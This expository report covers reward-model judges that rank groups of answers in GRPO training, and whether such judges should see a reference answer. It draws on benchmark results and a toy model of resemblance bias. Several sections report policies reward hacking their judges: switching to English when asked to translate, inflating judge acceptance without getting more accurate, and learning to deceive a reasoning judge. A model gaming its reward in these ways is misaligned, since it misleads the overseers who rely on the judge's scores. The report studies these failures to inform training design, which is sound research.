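# Whether a judge that ranks a group of answers should see the reference answer

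## How a judge that ranks a group of answers trains a model

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages. The raw model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Later stages teach it which continuations people would want. In one of these stages the model learns to copy answers it is given, and in another it writes its own answers and training favours the better ones.

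The copying stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It needs a reference answer for each prompt, written by a person or a stronger model, that the developers treat as good. Many papers call this the gold answer. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer, given the tokens before it. The model writes no answers in this stage, and training doesn't reward an equally good answer in different words.

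In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt. A separate rater evaluates the answer, and training uses the rating to make similar answers more or less likely. In mathematics and programming, the rater can be a short program that checks the final result or runs tests. No such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so developers use a second language model, the judge, and convert its verdicts into numbers.

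*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each update is an average over tokens, and each token contributes the change that would make it more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the tokens come from the reference data and the coefficient is always 1. In the kind of reinforcement learning this report covers, the tokens come from the policy's own answers, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. This kind of training doesn't use a reference answer unless someone chooses to include one.

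### GRPO and a group of four answers

A reward means little without a baseline. If an answer earns 7 out of 10, training should encourage it when the policy usually earns 5 and discourage it when the policy usually earns 9. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average reward of this group serves as the baseline. Each answer then gets an advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

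advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and a judge orders them from best to worst. A simple rank reward, which depends only on an answer's position in its group, gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 5/4, so the standard deviation is about 1.12.

| Position | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
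|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1.5 | −1.34 |

Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore pushes up the probability of the whole first-ranked answer and pushes down that of the whole fourth-ranked answer, with a weaker push on the two in between. It would do the same if all four answers were excellent or all four were poor. To keep the policy steady, clipping limits how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself. Papers call that copy the "reference model", which is unrelated to the reference answer.

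The choice of 3, 2, 1, 0 is arbitrary. *EvoRS* (2026) describes a mapping that runs from 1 for the best answer down to 0 for the worst, and *RankBuffer* (2026) spaces its rewards evenly between 1 and −1. All of these scales give the same advantages after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Small differences come from how the standard deviation is computed. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the size of the group, as above, whereas *RankBuffer* divides by one less, which would shrink the advantages in the table to about 1.16 and 0.39.

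Some versions of the algorithm skip the division, including Dr. GRPO, which *MatrixReward* (2026) uses as a baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why the division is contentious. When nearly all answers to a prompt are right, or nearly all are wrong, their spread is small, so dividing by it inflates their advantages. A strict ranking avoids this because four answers in four different positions always have the same spread.

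GRPO trains a policy on answers it can already produce. In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy wrote 64 answers to each training question, and its accuracy on a benchmark of competition mathematics rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. But the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was correct did not improve. Training made correct answers more frequent, but it does not seem to have enabled the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

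### Judges that score, compare or order

*JudgeStealer* (2026) defines three ways a judge can read answers. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge, which this report calls a "group-rank judge", puts the whole set in order. For a group of eight answers, a pointwise judge makes eight judgments, a pairwise judge makes 28 if it compares every pair, and a listwise judge makes a single long one.

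Pairwise verdicts must be converted into rewards. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses each answer's win rate across the group as its reward, and swaps the order of the two answers in half of the comparisons because judges tend to favour one position. *MatrixReward* also tests a variant that uses only the order of the win rates, not their values. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) builds its rewards from repeated tournaments among the answers.

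With a perfectly consistent judge, four answers would have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages would match those in the table. But *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in 5–9% of groups of four answers, a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If all three also beat D, they have the same win rate, so training doesn't favor any of them over the other two.

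A group-rank judge returns a single order, so it cannot contradict itself like that within one verdict. It can still return a different order when someone shuffles the answers or rewords the instructions. Such a judge is simple to build. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pastes the question and all eight answers into one prompt, asks for a list of scores, and feeds the scores directly into GRPO. The judge is the policy being trained, and it sees no reference answer. For mathematics problems, *URPO* skips the judge and checks each result against the known solution.

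### Are answers easier to judge together?

The usual argument for judging answers together appears in the documentation of OpenPipe's *RULER*, a ready-made reward function that shows a whole group of attempts to one judge. OpenPipe claims that language models can more easily rank several solutions against each other than score each alone, and that GRPO needs only relative scores anyway because it normalizes within the group. *RULER* requires no labelled data, and the documentation recommends groups of four to eight because very large ones can confuse the judge. OpenPipe reports that models trained with *RULER* slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks.

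The second claim holds with a qualification. *RULER*'s judge returns scores between 0 and 1 (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the documentation's example). OpenPipe's statement that only the rankings matter is a little too strong, because normalization removes the scores' overall level and scale but keeps their spacing. For scores of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.1, the advantages are about 0.73, 0.57, 0.42 and −1.72, so training pushes the third answer up, whereas a bare ranking would push it down.

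*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the first claim directly in machine translation. The same models judged the same translations in isolation and then jointly. Ranking accuracy was the share of pairs in a group that the judge put in the right order, with a tie counted as correct only if the true ratings also tied. Five of the test sets had quality ratings from human annotators. On a sixth, full of idioms and slang, the judge had to tell an expert's translation from a weaker system's best attempt. Averaged over the six, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56.17% in isolation and 70.11% jointly, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 51.69% to 67.73%. Random ordering would score about 40%.

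A good part of the average gain comes from the idiom set, where Gemini's score rose from 51.26% to 88.89%. Without that set, the average gain falls from about 14 points to about 9. Joint judging still scored higher on all six sets for both models. However, the test was somewhat easier than real training, because Yang and colleagues included the best-rated and worst-rated translations available in each group from the human-rated sets.

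Ties explain much of the trouble with isolated scores. Depending on the test set, Gemini gave the maximum mark to 28–64% of translations when it saw them alone and 22–40% when it saw them together. DeepSeek-R1's share fell further, from 19–47% to 3–13%. If every answer in a group gets full marks, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Yang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible mistranslation is easier to catch next to a good translation. In the idiom set, the good translation was a human reference that the judge saw as just another candidate, which suggests why a judge might benefit from seeing a reference.

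A more accurate judge should train a better policy, but there is less evidence for this. Yang and colleagues trained two small judges, one joint and one isolated, on Chinese–English data and used each as the reward for a translation model that wrote four answers per prompt. A separate model then graded the results. From Chinese into English, the two policies scored nearly the same, at 89.85 and 89.01. From English into seven other languages, the joint judge's policy scored 83.86, while the isolated judge's policy fell from 65.71 before training to 8.15. It had started answering in English regardless of the target language, and the isolated judge did not penalize this.

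This is reward hacking, where a policy gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the judge without doing the task better. Scoring each translation in isolation does not explain it alone, because another policy in the same experiment reached 82.00 after training on BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares each translation separately with a human reference.

The benefit is smaller on general chat tasks. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model five times with each kind of judge, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The model scored 49.1 before this training, 48.4 after training with pointwise scoring, 49.4 with joint ranking and 51.6 with pairwise win rates. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so the difference between pointwise scoring and joint ranking could be noise. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, pointwise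 scoring beat joint ranking by 7.93 to 7.33.

*RankBuffer* reports larger gains from a hybrid design. Its judge places each new answer in a stored ranking of earlier answers to the same prompt, then ranks together any answers that land in the same position. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the resulting policy scored 82.80, against 72.73 for GRPO with pointwise scores. But the same model was the judge in both training and the final test, so part of that gain may come from a closer fit to that judge's preferences. Reading answers together seems to improve the judge's ordering, at least in translation, and how much of that improvement carries over to the policy seems to depend on the task and the judge.

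### Where a reference answer can enter

None of this machinery requires a reference answer. Often one is lying around all the same, because the prompts come from a dataset that someone built for SFT. Developers can then put it to use in several places:

- In the judge's prompt. *JudgeStealer* lists a reference answer as optional context, next to the question, the candidate answers and the criteria. A judge that sees it is reference-guided, and one that does not is reference-free.
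- In the group, as a rival. The reference joins the policy's answers as one more candidate, without a label. Yang and colleagues did this in about half of the groups on which they trained their joint judge.
- As a pass mark. The judge compares each answer with the reference, and the answer earns reward for matching or beating it. *RankBuffer* cites an earlier method that counts wins against reference responses in this way.
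- As the source of a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. A person or a model reads the reference and writes the list, and the judge may then see only the list.
- In the training update itself. Developers can mix SFT on the reference into the reinforcement learning, or treat the reference as an extra answer with an advantage of its own. The judge need not know about it.

These uses can be combined, and they carry different risks. The first, the one in dispute here, is the simplest to implement because it only adds a paragraph to the prompt.

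GRPO trains on the policy's own answers, so the policy is never trained directly on the tokens of a reference in the judge's prompt. The reference affects training only through the judge's ranking of the group. If it helps the judge detect errors or omissions, better answers get the positive advantages. But the judge may also rank answers higher for resembling the reference, and then each update moves the policy toward the same text that SFT would have trained it to copy.

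## The case for showing the judge the reference answer

If a policy writes four solutions to a physics problem that the judge can't solve, the judge still has to rank them. It can check some things without knowing the answer, such as whether a solution contradicts itself or skips part of the question. Otherwise, it can rely only on features that usually accompany correct work, such as a confident tone and tidy steps, but a wrong solution can have all of them. If the judge ranks a wrong solution first, GRPO raises the probability of every token in it. Over many updates, the policy learns to produce those features instead of correct solutions.

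*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers can't trust a model to grade tasks it hasn't mastered. The paper proposes giving the judge "privileged information" that the models under evaluation don't see, such as a reference answer. With a correct solution in its prompt, the judge only has to work out which answer agrees with that solution, which is usually much easier than solving the problem.

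### Eleven judges with and without a reference

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this idea with 11 openly available language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read an instruction and two answers and picked the better one. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the same answer as human annotators, averaged over two passes with the answers in opposite orders. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o, a more capable model than any of the judges, wrote the references. The last two columns below show accuracy with the researchers' own reference-free prompt and then with RefEval, their reference-guided prompt.

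| Dataset | Content | Pairs | No reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | Instructions where one answer is objectively better | 100 | 83.4% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | The worse answer has a misleading surface appeal | 319 | 67.8% | 74.9% |
| MTBench | Multi-turn conversations | 200 | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum | Summaries written to detailed instructions | 411 | 71.0% | 74.5% |
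| HREF | Five task types, including extraction and rewriting | 355 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | | 1,385 in total | 73.7% | 79.1% |

LLMBar-Adversarial is the most relevant dataset for this argument. Its worse answers depart from the instruction but have an engaging tone or better formatting, so a judge that rewards what sounds right will choose them. One older reference-free prompt scored 54.0% on this dataset, barely better than guessing. RefEval improved on the researchers' own reference-free prompt by 7.1 points.

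The gain on MTBench is less convincing. The older prompt that did badly on the adversarial pairs scored 76.5% on MTBench without a reference, almost level with RefEval's 76.7%. Across all five datasets, the best method that used no reference averaged 74.0%, which would make RefEval's benefit 5.1 points instead of 5.4.

References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy, because the 11 judges would also agree more if they all favoured whichever answer looked more like the reference. On LLMBar-Adversarial, agreement rose by only 2.0 points, despite the large gain in accuracy.

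Adding a reference to the prompt improves accuracy only slightly by itself. Shi and colleagues also tested two older pairs of prompts, in which the reference-guided version includes little instruction on how to use the reference. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.0% with one pair and from 72.5% to 74.8% with the other. RefEval includes explicit instructions for using the reference. Shi and colleagues argue that the older prompts treat it as supplementary information, which would let a judge decide from the two answers alone.

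The source of the reference matters too. When each judge used one of the older prompts with a reference it had written itself, average accuracy was 73.3%, one point above the plain version of that prompt and slightly below the researchers' own reference-free prompt. Writing a reference doesn't give a judge knowledge it lacks, and if the judge has misunderstood the question, its reference will probably contain the same mistake. The gain was slightly larger for the two largest judges (from 81.3% to 82.9%) than for judges with up to 9 billion parameters (from 67.9% to 68.5%).

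### Which judges gain

The average hides large differences between judges. This table compares the researchers' own two prompts for each one.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
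| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |

The three judges that scored lowest without a reference gained the most from seeing one, while the three that scored highest gained almost nothing or got worse. The one complication is that Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B nearly tied without a reference. This pattern is what the argument predicts, since a reference should add little for a judge that can already pick the better answer. Shi and colleagues also claim that every judge improved by a statistically significant amount, but in their own figures Qwen-2.5-14B got worse and the change for Llama-3.1-70B is well within the margin of error.

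Most of the gain that Shi and colleagues highlight for Llama-3-8B, about 17.4 points (from 60.1% to 77.5%), comes from replacing an older reference-free prompt with a better one. That change added 12.2 points, and the step to RefEval added only 5.2. The average gain may also be closer to four points than to five and a half, because the rows in the table average 75.8% and 80.0%, not the 73.7% and 79.1% reported for the same judges and datasets.

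A frontier judge needs references from a better source than itself. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 87.6% with references it had written and 86.8% without them. Shi and colleagues therefore tried human editing on LLMBar-Adversarial. They randomly picked 23 pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged with its own references, and one of the researchers revised those references after seeing only the instructions.

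| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

All four judges improved after the edits, but the evidence is weak. If the percentages cover all 319 pairs, GPT-4o's extra 1.6 points are about five pairs. Because the edits targeted pairs it had misjudged, its score was much more likely to rise than fall. Elsewhere in the paper, Shi and colleagues give 88.9% for what appears to be GPT-4o with its own unedited references, which would erase the gain. The other judges' gains are somewhat better evidence because nobody chose the pairs based on those judges' mistakes.

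### Problems that the judge cannot solve

*Graders should cheat* covers harder material, although its best-known benchmark result is not about reference answers. The privileged information in that test was a set of rating guidelines. With them, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 88.1% to 94.4% on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%. The researchers wrote some of the guidelines by hand, and Gemini Pro derived the others from samples of rated responses. The result shows that a judge benefits from knowing what raters want, but a reference answer may not contain that information.

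Vibe-Eval is a closer test. It has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer by a human expert. Zhou and colleagues had graders compare two models' responses and measured how well the verdicts correlated with the average human rating (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship). They gave graders different combinations of reference answers, guidelines and image descriptions. The reference answer helped most, raising the correlation by more than 0.20. With all three, the correlation more than doubled, and both Gemini models matched the average human rating better than individual human graders did. Human graders also improved with the extra material, but by less.

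The clearest evidence comes from a set of 148 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved only about 10%. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and language models then judged the same pairs with and without a worked reference solution. Seeing the reference raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts by 0.37, to 0.71. Every model improved, and small models with the reference clearly outperformed all the models without it.

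A program that only checked the final answers reached a correlation of 0.60 on the same pairs. It declared a tie whenever both solutions were right or both were wrong. The best graders scored higher, probably because a judge with a worked solution can also tell which of two failed attempts got further. This ability matters for a group-rank judge on hard problems, where most of the answers in a group may be wrong.

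Zhou and colleagues also checked whether privileged information makes judges less sensitive to appearance. For each grading error on Vibe-Eval, they asked whether a known bias would have produced the same mistake. A preference for longer responses could explain 73.3% of errors without privileged information and 63.6% with it. For a preference for formatting, the share fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share that the judge's preference for its own responses could explain did not fall (43.3% without, 45.5% with). These percentages are rough because they seem to be based on a few dozen errors at most. But they suggest that a reference would not remove self-preference in a design like *URPO*, where the policy judges its own answers.

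### What happens when policies train against reference-free judges

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a benchmark does, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction earns reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One model wrote several answers to each question and then judged them without a reference. Training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and the preferred answers were ones the judge had accepted as correct. A separate program compared the final answers with the known solutions, but training did not use its results.

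Zhou ran this five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. Each row below gives results on 256 held-out questions before and after training.

| Run | Share the judge accepted | Share actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 |
| Seed 1 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 |
| Seed 2 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 |
| Seed 3 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 |
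| Seed 4 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 |

In three runs, the judge accepted many more answers although the policy's accuracy hardly changed. The other two runs showed no such inflation, so a reference-free judge doesn't always produce this failure. But a developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have mistaken the three bad runs for the successful ones. The effect was larger with Qwen3-4B as policy and judge, where the acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938 over three seeds, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

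The size of the problem depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is:

gap = (share of wrong answers × rate at which the judge accepts them) − (share of correct answers × rate at which the judge rejects them)

The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept that share high in the Qwen runs by using an answer format that suppressed the policy's reasoning. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 0.836, and the gap after training was only 0.086. Judging without the reference answer seems most dangerous on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks on which developers most want it to improve.

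Better reference-free judges did not solve the problem. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, accepted 57% of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the known solution in a control experiment, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

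That control supports the use of known answers, but it doesn't show that a language model judge would behave as well with a reference in its prompt. Zhou's proposed remedy needs no supplied reference. A verifier solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and that answer earns reward only if it matches the verifier's. In three further Gemma runs, the verifier, Qwen3-4B, accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers, and its acceptance rate stayed almost equal to the policy's true accuracy. However, the policy didn't become more accurate.

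Zhou calls a judge "anchored" when the answer under review sways its verdict. This is unrelated to an absolute anchor, which is a fixed standard of quality outside the group. A judge can avoid being swayed, even with the policy's answer in view, if it commits to its own solution first. On a sample of 128 questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only asked it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own solution first.

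This seems to clash with Shi and colleagues' finding that self-written references hardly help, but the tasks probably explain the difference. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the GSM8K problems on its own, and a judge can check a numerical result for an exact match. Shi and colleagues' tasks are mostly open-ended, so a judge can't grade them that way.

The remedy also fails when the judge can't do the task. In a programming experiment without any training, Zhou had a judge select from 16 candidate programs and compared how often it accepted the selected program with how often such programs passed hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, the gap between the two rates narrowed from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 0.588 to 0.637. A judge like that needs outside knowledge,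 and a reference answer is an obvious way to provide it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and used those judges as the reward in GRPO. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking, with the training judge's scores approaching the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Using a larger non-reasoning judge delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it.

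Policies trained with the main reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the most successful policies, they found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of giving better answers. The same policy scored 89.6% for creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ahead of several much stronger models. High scores from a capable judge that didn't see a reference answer therefore did not guarantee good answers.

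Liu and colleagues also tested whether extra information would help a judge that did not reason. They had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave the rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the rubrics raised the judge's score from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning, and from 87.82 to 89.72 with fine-tuning. Policies trained with the fine-tuned judge still ended up reward hacking. With rubrics, that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, at 89.34, but the two judges led to very different training results.

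This is a problem for any argument that rests on judge accuracy alone, including the case for references. A judge can be more accurate on a fixed set of answers and still misjudge the unusual answers that training produces. But the rubrics were not derived from reference answers, so the test doesn't show that references would fail in the same way. Shi and colleagues do report that training with reference-guided judges produced better policies than training with reference-free ones.

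### Does the benefit depend on weak judges and good references?

On ordinary instructions, these results matter little for a developer with a strong judge. The strongest judges in Shi and colleagues' main comparison gained about one point at most from seeing references, and GPT-4o gained less than a point from its own references. Most of these judges date from 2024, and newer ones should need even less help with the same datasets.

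But whether a judge is weak or strong depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader of Olympiad problems in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, yet it gained the most from the worked solutions. As models improve, developers move on to harder problems, and some of those will again be too hard for the judge. References would then matter most for specialist or very difficult prompts.

Weak judges are also cheaper to run, which matters because training needs so many verdicts. Comparing every pair among five answers to each of 60,000 prompts takes 600,000 judgments. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to write one reference for each of their 60,000 training prompts. Developers could have a strong model write one reference per prompt and a cheaper model do the repeated judging.

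A small judge gains almost as much from a weak model's references as from a strong model's. On four of the datasets, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% without a reference, 73.1% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a model of similar size, and 73.5% with references from GPT-4o. Tulu-2-7B's references barely helped Llama-3.1-70B, raising its accuracy from 83.2% to 83.4%, while GPT-4o's raised it to 85.6%. A strong judge needs references from a still stronger model or a human expert, and these are hardest to get for the problems where the judge needs them most.

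## The case for withholding the reference answer

Many prompts have several good answers, and even an excellent reference is only one of them. Suppose someone asks how to speed up a slow spreadsheet, and the reference recommends replacing formulas that recalculate constantly. One of the policy's answers gives the same advice a little less clearly. Another explains that the file has outgrown a spreadsheet and shows how to move it to a database, which would help this user more. A judge that has read the reference can easily confirm the formula advice but has nothing to check the database advice against, so it may prefer the weaker answer. If the database answer lands in the lower half of the group, GRPO makes it less likely.

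A judge without the reference could make the same mistake, but it would have no consistent reason to prefer the formula advice. The case for withholding the reference rests on this difference. A judge that sees the reference may make fewer errors, but more of them favor answers that resemble it. Resemblance bias is the part of the judge's preference that depends on similarity to the reference rather than on quality.

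### What the prompts ask for

Even a judge that works correctly can show resemblance bias, because some prompts instruct it to. Shi and colleagues' RefEval prompt shares most of its text with their reference-free prompt. Both tell the judge to check whether an output follows the instruction precisely, look for factual errors and mark down needless explanation. RefEval adds the reference, which it describes as effective and factually correct, and an instruction to check facts against it. The case for references depends on this help.

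But RefEval also has the judge "compare how closely an output matches this successful Reference Output" and discourage extraneous content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". Under both instructions, the database advice would count against its answer, and so would a warning about a risk missing from the reference. A lenient judge could decide that a useful addition isn't extraneous, but the prompt includes no standard for deciding that except the reference.

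RefMatch, the researchers' other prompt, goes further and has the judge decide only which output is more similar to the reference. Shi and colleagues describe the judge's role as that of a "semantic and stylistic matcher", so tone and format count as well as content. The judge is told to work out first which aspects of the reference matter, and to give no credit for matching words or format unless the output satisfies the instruction. That should stop a wrong answer from winning by copying the reference's phrases, but it doesn't help an answer that satisfies the instruction in a different way.

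Similarity to a strong model's answer is a useful clue for a weak judge. The 11 smaller judges agreed with human annotators more often with RefMatch than with no reference. But GPT-4o scored 84.6% with RefMatch and 86.8% without a reference. A judge that can already recognize quality seems to do worse when it has to look for similarity instead.

Other prompts are milder. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, ask the judge to compare each response with a human-written one for particular purposes, such as checking facts, word count and natural language. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 by how well it compares to the reference, which serves as a benchmark. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) uses almost the same wording to produce rewards during reinforcement learning. This wording allows for an answer better than the reference,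 but neither prompt includes instructions for rating one.

### Fewer errors of a worse kind

A simple model shows how a reference can make a judge more accurate and still harm training. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from any paper. It treats the judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus some error:

- Without a reference: score = quality + noise, where the noise has standard deviation t.
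- With a reference: score = quality + smaller noise + resemblance bonus, where the noise has standard deviation u and the bonus has standard deviation b.

The noise varies at random from one judgment to the next. The bonus is higher for answers that look more like the reference. Take two answers whose quality differs by d. The judge orders them correctly unless the difference between their errors outweighs d. If quality, noise and bonus are independent, and the errors follow a normal distribution, then:

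probability of the correct order = Φ(d / (√2 × s))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and s is the total error in one score. The value of s is t without a reference and √(u² + b²) with one. The table uses a quality gap of 1.

| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | t = 1.5 | u = 0.5 |
| Resemblance bonus | none | b = 0.8 |
| Total error, s | 1.5 | 0.94 |
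| Probability of the correct order | 68% | 77% |
| Share of error variance due to resemblance | 0% | 72% |

The judge that sees the reference is clearly better on a benchmark. But about 72% of its remaining error variance (0.64 out of 0.89) comes from favouring answers that resemble the reference, and this bias affects training differently from random noise.

Suppose the policy can pick up a habit, such as using the same kind of headings, that makes its answers one standard deviation more like the references but no better. Over 10,000 judged answers, the bonus for this habit adds up to 8,000 points. The reference-free judge's noise is as often negative as positive, so it typically adds up to only about 150 points (1.5 × √10,000). The noise slows learning, but the steady bonus trains the policy to adopt the habit. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026)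 similarly warns that the optimization loop can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring. The paper gives this as a reason for testing judges in training, not as a measured result.

The model overrates the reference-free judge because it treats all of that judge's error as random. Real judges also favour length, formatting and a confident tone, and those preferences accumulate in the same way. Withholding the reference removes only one steady bias, and some of the others may grow, because extra information seemed to make Zhou and colleagues' judges less sensitive to length.

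Another assumption of the model is that resemblance to the reference is unrelated to quality. Early in training, the reference is often better than anything the policy writes, so answers that resemble it tend to be better too, and the bonus for resemblance is useful. That link weakens as the policy improves, and once the policy can write better answers than the reference, the bonus holds it back. The case for withholding the reference is therefore strongest when the policy is already good or the references are mediocre.

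### Ranking and small differences in quality

Ranking makes the bias matter more when the answers in a group are close in quality. Let q be the standard deviation of quality within a group. Ignoring noise, the correlation between the judge's score and resemblance is:

correlation = b / √(q² + b²)

With b = 1, the correlation is 0.20 when q = 5, 0.71 when q = 1 and 0.98 when q = 0.2. At q = 0.2, the judge is ranking almost entirely by resemblance. The next table applies the same bonuses to two imaginary groups, one from early in training and one from later.

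| Answer | Resemblance bonus | Early quality | Early score | Late quality | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

The judge ranks the early group correctly despite the bonuses, but the same bonuses completely reverse its ranking of the late group. With rank rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best late answer gets an advantage of −1.34 and the worst gets +1.34. These advantages are as large as those in the early group, although the quality gap between best and worst has shrunk from 8 points to 0.6.

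Replacing ranks with scores doesn't help if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. With b = 1, an answer that is one standard deviation more like the reference gains one raw point, whatever q is. After the division, it gains 0.20 when q = 5 and 0.98 when q = 0.2, so the reward for resemblance grows about fivefold as the quality differences shrink. Variants that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, keep this reward constant.

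A judge that doesn't see the reference answer would also assign full-size advantages in the late group. But if its errors were random, its ranking would vary from group to group, and most of the wrong updates would cancel out.

The effect depends on the ratio of b to q, and both may shrink as a policy settles on one way of answering, because its answers then differ less in resemblance to the reference as well as in quality. If b and q shrink in proportion, the correlation doesn't change. The bias dominates the ranking when answers converge in quality but still differ in approach or style, which is most likely on open-ended prompts. A judge that can declare ties could also avoid ranking near-equal answers.

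### Imitation through a judge is not SFT

Drifting toward the references through a judge's ranking differs from repeating SFT. SFT favours the reference's exact wording, token by token. The judge ranks whole answers that the policy wrote, so a paraphrase that shares hardly a phrase with the reference can still come first. The policy can't learn a point in the reference from the ranking if no answer in any group mentions it.

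The policy gradually comes to resemble the references in whatever ways the judge notices, such as approach, points covered, length or tone. Because it never sees the references, it can learn only the general habits of whoever wrote them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the references for Shi and colleagues' main training runs, so any bias toward resemblance in those runs would have favoured that model's habits.

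In one respect, a resemblance reward could narrow the policy more than SFT does. Suppose that for similar prompts, 60% of the references take one approach and 40% take another. SFT trains the policy to use both in roughly those proportions. A policy that only maximizes expected resemblance would use the more common approach every time. The penalty for drifting from the frozen earlier copy of the policy limits this effect, but the reward still pushes the policy toward the more common approach.

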